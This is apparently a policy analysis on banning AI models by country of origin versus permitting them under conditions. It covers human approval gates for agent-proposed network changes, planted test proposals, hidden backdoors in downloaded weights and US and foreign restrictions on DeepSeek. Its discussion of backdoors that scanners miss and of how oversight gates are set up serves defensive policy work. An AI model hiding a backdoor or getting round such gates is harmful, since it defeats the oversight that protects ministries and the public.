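There are reasons to keep human approvers even if they are not good at reviewing a thousand requests. They know things that no rule contains, such as that the embassy moved out last week or that the ambassador never asked for remote access, and they can be held responsible. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research in which having to answer to others reduced automation bias, while time pressure and complex tasks appeared to increase it. Accountability is unlikely to have that benefit if an approver has 29 seconds per decision, and she would be blamed for mistakes that almost anyone would have made.

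*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) puts the gate's checks in a sensible order, with fixed prohibitions first, then automatic approval, and human review only for the remaining actions. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. Anthropic argues for automated checks but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

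For the proposals that remain, the approver could look up which addresses the new building should have before seeing what the agent proposes to open. The screen should also show related changes from recent weeks, to reveal harmful combinations. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes such a display, which links a request to earlier actions and shows their combined consequences.

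The ministry also needs to measure what share of harmful proposals its approvers catch. Airports test their security staff by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. The ministry could similarly add its own harmful proposals to the queue, with the gate set to block them whatever the approver decides. With 100 such tests, a measured catch rate of 80 per cent would be accurate to within about eight percentage points. If the rate fell during long shifts, the ministry could shorten them. The tests would cover only the kinds of harm the ministry's engineers had thought of.

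These measures suit the network better than the visa code. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Checking an address against a register is easy, but finding a missing login check in 500 lines of code can take about as long as writing the code. Even a rested, well-trained programmer may miss it, so the ministry would probably gain more by having her write tests for the visa system before she sees the model's code.

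## Banning by origin or permitting under conditions

Skilled staff have to keep planting test proposals for approvers, writing separate tests for the model's code and updating the gate's rules. A government can avoid much of this work by refusing the model. A ban by origin excludes a model because its developer answers to a rival state, regardless of test results or where the model runs. Permission under conditions depends instead on the artefact (the particular weights and the software that comes with them) and the deployment (who runs the model, what it can reach and what job it does).

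If the ministry regards China as a rival, a ban by origin would rule out the ministry's downloaded copy of Kimi for all three jobs. The ban would still let a hosted American model write the border assessment with no further checks, even though every prompt would leave the country. Permitting models under conditions might allow Kimi for the network job and rule out both models for the assessment.

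### The case for exclusion

The case for banning models by origin starts with the state's legal power over its companies. CyberScoop describes a report on DeepSeek that compares the company with Huawei and ZTE, because Chinese law can require all three to hand over user data on request. That power matters most for hosted models, because the operator holds the prompts. With downloaded weights, the Chinese government would have to tamper with the model before its release or wait for the customer to install the next version, and excluding the developer guards against both.

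Banning models by origin also doesn't require detecting anything wrong with them. A rule that admits models after testing depends on the quality of the tests, and existing scanners would probably miss a backdoor that a capable intelligence service had hidden carefully. More testing would therefore do little to reassure an official who thinks such a backdoor is reasonably likely.

The third argument is that waiting makes foreign technology more expensive to remove. Besides Huawei, the House Homeland Security Committee points to DJI, the Chinese drone maker. Police departments, farmers and power companies were already flying its drones when the US government restricted new foreign-made models in December 2025. The committee thinks China wants the same dependence in AI, and quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who described China's approach as cheap technology exports combined with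 "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". This is a good reason to act early, but less clearly a reason to restrict models by origin, because a ministry can also make later removal cheaper by keeping a register of its models and a second model ready to take over.

A ban is harder to administer than it looks because some American products are built on Chinese weights. Officials need to know what is inside each product, as well as which company makes it.

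Excluding models by origin also requires someone to decide which states count as rivals. The US government used its power over Anthropic in June 2026, so a European government that excluded every developer whose home state might interfere would have very few models left. Most European governments would reply that the United States is an ally and China is not. That is a reasonable ground for treating them differently, but it relies on a judgement about intentions, and an ally's intentions can change before a ministry has time to replace its software.

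### The House committees' recommendations

The two House committees that investigated American companies' use of Chinese models published 12 recommendations on 20 November 2026. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also call for an American open-weight programme, a standard for where models come from, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials" (a list of the models and other components inside a product).

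These proposals are milder than the committees' language about Chinese AI. They would exclude Chinese models from certain functions but not restrict ordinary commercial use. The bill of materials would help under either principle, because a buyer has to know it has a model before it can ban or test it.

None of this is law. Congress or the agencies would have to adopt it.

Another group of recommendations would penalise Chinese developers for extracting capabilities from American models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese developers of training their models on answers harvested from American ones, a practice known as distillation. This is a different accusation from planting backdoors in the models they release.

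### American restrictions on DeepSeek

The restrictions already in force mostly single out DeepSeek. A December 2025 law targeted its use in the intelligence agencies' national security systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The Defense Department bars its agencies and contractors from using DeepSeek, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Cotton.

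The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also ordered DeepSeek AI removed from civilian agencies' IT systems, in an order dated 24 July 2026 that it made public only in October (Nagle (2026), in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*). It used a procedure that Congress created in 2018. A council reviews a supplier or product and can recommend its exclusion (Inside Government Contracts (2025), in *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*). DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for military ones, and the Director of National Intelligence's office for intelligence agencies.

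Under the order, civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have, including other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology. An agency with a compelling reason, such as harm to a critical mission, could request an exception within 60 days, but it had to describe any other safeguards it would use. If the 60 days ran from the date on the order, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public notice.

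Most of DHS's reasons, as Bot Mutiny reports them, concern DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek's servers are in China, its accounts collect personal data, staff might type sensitive information into its applications, and security researchers had found serious flaws in its iPhone app. One reason concerns the models themselves, which DHS warned "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

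An agency that ran DeepSeek's weights on an isolated server would avoid nearly all the dangers on that list, but it would apparently still have to remove the weights or request an exception. DHS may have had better evidence in the council's classified or unpublished material, but its public reasons justify a ban on the service much better than a ban on the weights.

Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that the order does not cover private use and that agencies will struggle to track down the third-party products. The order also covers only DeepSeek and its affiliates, so it does not apply to Moonshot's Kimi, the strongest open-weight model.

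Some members of Congress want to close that gap. Senator Tom Cotton (2026), who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 29 July that he was concerned about American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models. He proposed extending the existing prohibitions to more of these models and banning all federal contractors from using them.

A bill introduced in June 2025, the No Adversarial AI Act, would stop federal agencies from buying or using models from companies tied to China and other foreign adversaries. MeriTalk reported that agencies could get an exception with approval from Congress and the White House budget office. The government would also publish a list of the systems concerned, according to The Washington Times (2025). The bill had bipartisan support but had not passed by October 2026, when its sponsor, John Moolenaar, welcomed the DHS order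 (House Select Committee on China, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026).

Several American states acted earlier. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes an order that kept DeepSeek off state-issued devices and prohibited anyone from using it over the state's wireless networks. Rules like this suit an app that sends data to China, but they do little about a model inside a product the state has bought from another company.

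### The case for conditions

On 24 July 2026, the date on the DHS order, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a joint statement, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", arguing that open weights let customers control their own data, test and adapt a model, and run it wherever they need it. They conceded that nobody can recall weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they thought prohibition was the wrong response, because closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and defenders need models as good as the attackers'.

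The statement does not mention China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, it appeared four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. The signatories also did not distinguish between a service that a foreign company runs and foreign weights on domestic servers. The Little Tech Association made that distinction in its own letter the same month, and it is the more useful one for the ministry.

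Many signatories of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* sell chips, cloud services or products that benefit from cheap open models. At first, none of them sold access to a closed leading model, so the statement also served their interests against competitors that did. This concern about self-interest weakened somewhat when Google and OpenAI joined. A later version of the statement lists more than 200 signatories, including DoorDash, one of the companies the House committees investigated.

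Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a blanket ban. He favoured controls based on a model's capability and risk of misuse, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*. Such controls would mainly protect the public from criminals who use a strong model, and the ministry could not rely on them to determine whether the model was safe for its owner.

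Some evidence supports the claim that openness helps outsiders find problems. CrowdStrike, another signatory, found R1's political flaws by running the weights itself, which it could not have done with a closed model. But a flaw that appears when Tibet is mentioned is much easier to find than a backdoor designed to stay hidden. Openness is therefore a good reason to prefer a downloadable model to a hosted one, but a weaker reason to trust that model.

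Matsuoka argues on technical grounds against judging models by origin. Because many people besides the developer can introduce a backdoor, he would assess each exact artefact and deployment on its "lineage and behavior". He also argues that a clean model in a harness with too many permissions can do more damage than a compromised model with no permissions, a risk that a ban by origin does not address.

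Assessing a model's lineage also takes origin into account, but in a more useful way. Lineage covers who trained the weights, who changed them afterwards and who supplied the file, whereas a ban is usually based on where the company is located. A ministry that assessed lineage would still treat a Chinese developer's legal position as relevant to a task involving China. It would also notice when an American product contained a Chinese model.

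Some people who favor permitting models under conditions want one security standard for every model. This would work well for resistance to hijacking, which testers can measure and which varied greatly between models from two Chinese developers. But a standard could not certify that a model has no backdoor, because no available test can show that. The conditions therefore have to limit what an approved model can do, which still requires the ministry to control the execution boundary.

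Conditions are also hard to maintain. If a town council permits Chinese models only on isolated servers but can't afford those servers, it has in effect banned the models. If nobody checks which servers its staff use, they can run the models on any of them. Brookings argues that rules penalising open-weight models would favour closed ones. Expensive conditions could favour closed models too, just as a ban would.

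### Rules in other countries

Governments outside the United States have set different limits on foreign AI models. The Czech cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, warned about DeepSeek in July 2025, and the government barred the state administration from using its products. The warning covered DeepSeek's apps, websites and programming interfaces, but not open models that users run locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers.

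NÚKIB was concerned about DeepSeek's access to user data, which local hosting removes. The exemption therefore fits the reason for the rule better than the American order does. The exemption does not address backdoors or slanted answers, so a Czech ministry relying on it would still need a gate for the network job and some other safeguard for political analysis.

In February 2025, Australia ordered its government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services from their systems and devices. Taiwan banned the use of DeepSeek in government agencies and critical infrastructure, citing the risk of information leaking across the border. Neither government stopped private citizens from using the app. Taiwan has more reason than most governments to exclude Chinese models outright, because so much of its government's work concerns its dispute with China.

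In January 2025, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers to address privacy concerns. At about the same time, the finance ministry told its staff to avoid AI tools on office devices, naming both ChatGPT and DeepSeek, because of the risk to confidential data. The ministry's rule thus covered both an American and a Chinese service, while the government accepted a Chinese model if it ran in India. These decisions were based almost entirely on how the models were deployed rather than where they came from, although hosting a model in India does not show what it might have learned before it arrived.

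France's approach in 2026 depends on the task, as with its advice to ministries to use DeepSeek only for generating code.

Most of these rules cover where data goes, and few cover what the model writes. That focus made sense in early 2025, when the main worry was civil servants entering data into a Chinese app, but it makes less sense for a ministry that runs a Chinese model on its own servers and lets it propose changes to the ministry's network.

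### What refusal costs

The first drawback of banning models by origin is that users are left with weaker tools. Hedlin (2026) observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. The House committees accept this too, even though they want to restrict Chinese models. Their second finding is that no American open-weight model can match the Chinese ones on both price and performance, and the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) refers to a choice between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

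The second drawback of a ban is higher prices. Nearly 200 American startups have argued that losing cheap models would raise their development costs and strengthen the larger vendors, according to TechRepublic. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made a similar case to lawmakers in December 2026 (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Both groups would pay the higher prices, so they may exaggerate the increase. But even companies that compete with Chinese developers have spoken against a ban. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman as saying that "having more models is a good thing".

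For a country without a leading developer, the biggest drawback of banning models by origin may be dependence on another foreign supplier. A European ministry that replaces Kimi with a hosted American model escapes the Chinese government's influence but exposes itself to the kind of cut-off that removed access to Fable in June 2026. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), American senators warned that allies who cannot predict their access to American models will plan around that uncertainty, which creates an opening for China.

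Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries its GPS signal in a crisis, so Europe, Russia and China built their own systems at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe did so even though it had been allied with the United States for decades. A leading AI model is harder to duplicate because it becomes outdated within months, whereas a navigation satellite keeps working for years.

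A rough calculation shows when these costs are worth paying. Let *p* be the chance that a hidden flaw in the excluded model harms the ministry during the years it would be in use, and *p*′ the same chance for its replacement. Let *L* be the loss if that happens, and *C* the extra cost of the replacement over the same period. The ban saves money if

(*p* − *p*′) × *L* > *C*

Suppose *p* is 3 per cent, *p*′ is 1 per cent, the loss would be €100 million and the replacement costs an extra €1 million. The ban avoids an expected loss of €2 million, so it is worth the cost. If a good gate and good backups would cut the possible loss to €10 million, the ban avoids an expected loss of only €200,000 and is no longer worth the cost.

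These figures are invented, and a fuller version would add the expected cost of removing the model later. But two points follow from the formula that the public argument tends to miss. The benefit of a ban depends on how much safer the replacement is, so replacing one foreign model with another that nobody has examined may achieve little. And a gate weakens the case for a ban only where it reduces the loss, which it does for the ministry's network but hardly at all for the border assessment, where the case for a ban is about as strong with a gate as without one.

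### Five uses under each principle

The table applies a strict version of each principle to a model from a rival state. The entries for permitting under conditions are judgements based on how well a government can limit or check each kind of output.

| Use | Exclusion by origin | Permission under conditions | Likely cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | No, even on domestic servers. | Yes, if an official edits the text and the subject does not touch the home state's interests. A hosted model will do if the prompts contain nothing private. | Small, because many models write well enough. |
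| Coding | No, including programming tools built on the model. | Yes, with tests that people write beforehand, human review and a record of which code the model wrote. Programs that protect secrets need stricter limits. | Higher prices or somewhat weaker tools. |
| Network operation | No. | Yes, on domestic servers, for limited changes that pass the gate. The ministry keeps separate alarms and puts backups out of the model's reach. | Possibly large, if the alternative is a weaker defence or a hosted model that another state can cut off. |
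| Intelligence analysis | No. | No for subjects that involve the home state. Elsewhere, the model may find and translate documents if analysts see the originals. | Small where the state has its own specialists, larger where it lacks linguists. |
| Military decisions | No. | No for decisions to use force. | Slower analysis, or reliance on an ally's model. |

The two principles come closest to agreeing in the last two rows, which cover intelligence and military decisions. A rival state has its strongest motive to interfere with these decisions, and the conditions protect them least. An officer deciding whether to fire may have only seconds to judge the model's advice, and nobody can undo the decision afterwards. The advice also affects what the officer believes, which the gate does not control. Replacing a Chinese model with an American one would remove the rival's motive, but the officer would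 have no more time to notice a mistake.

The main disagreement is over whether to allow these models for coding and network operation. A ban gives up useful tools to avoid a danger that nobody has yet demonstrated in a major released model. Permitting the models under conditions depends on staff reviewing code and maintaining a gate properly for years. A ministry with good engineers has reason to permit them under conditions for both jobs. A ministry that does not know which models its existing software contains should probably start with an inventory, since it could not enforce either rule without one.
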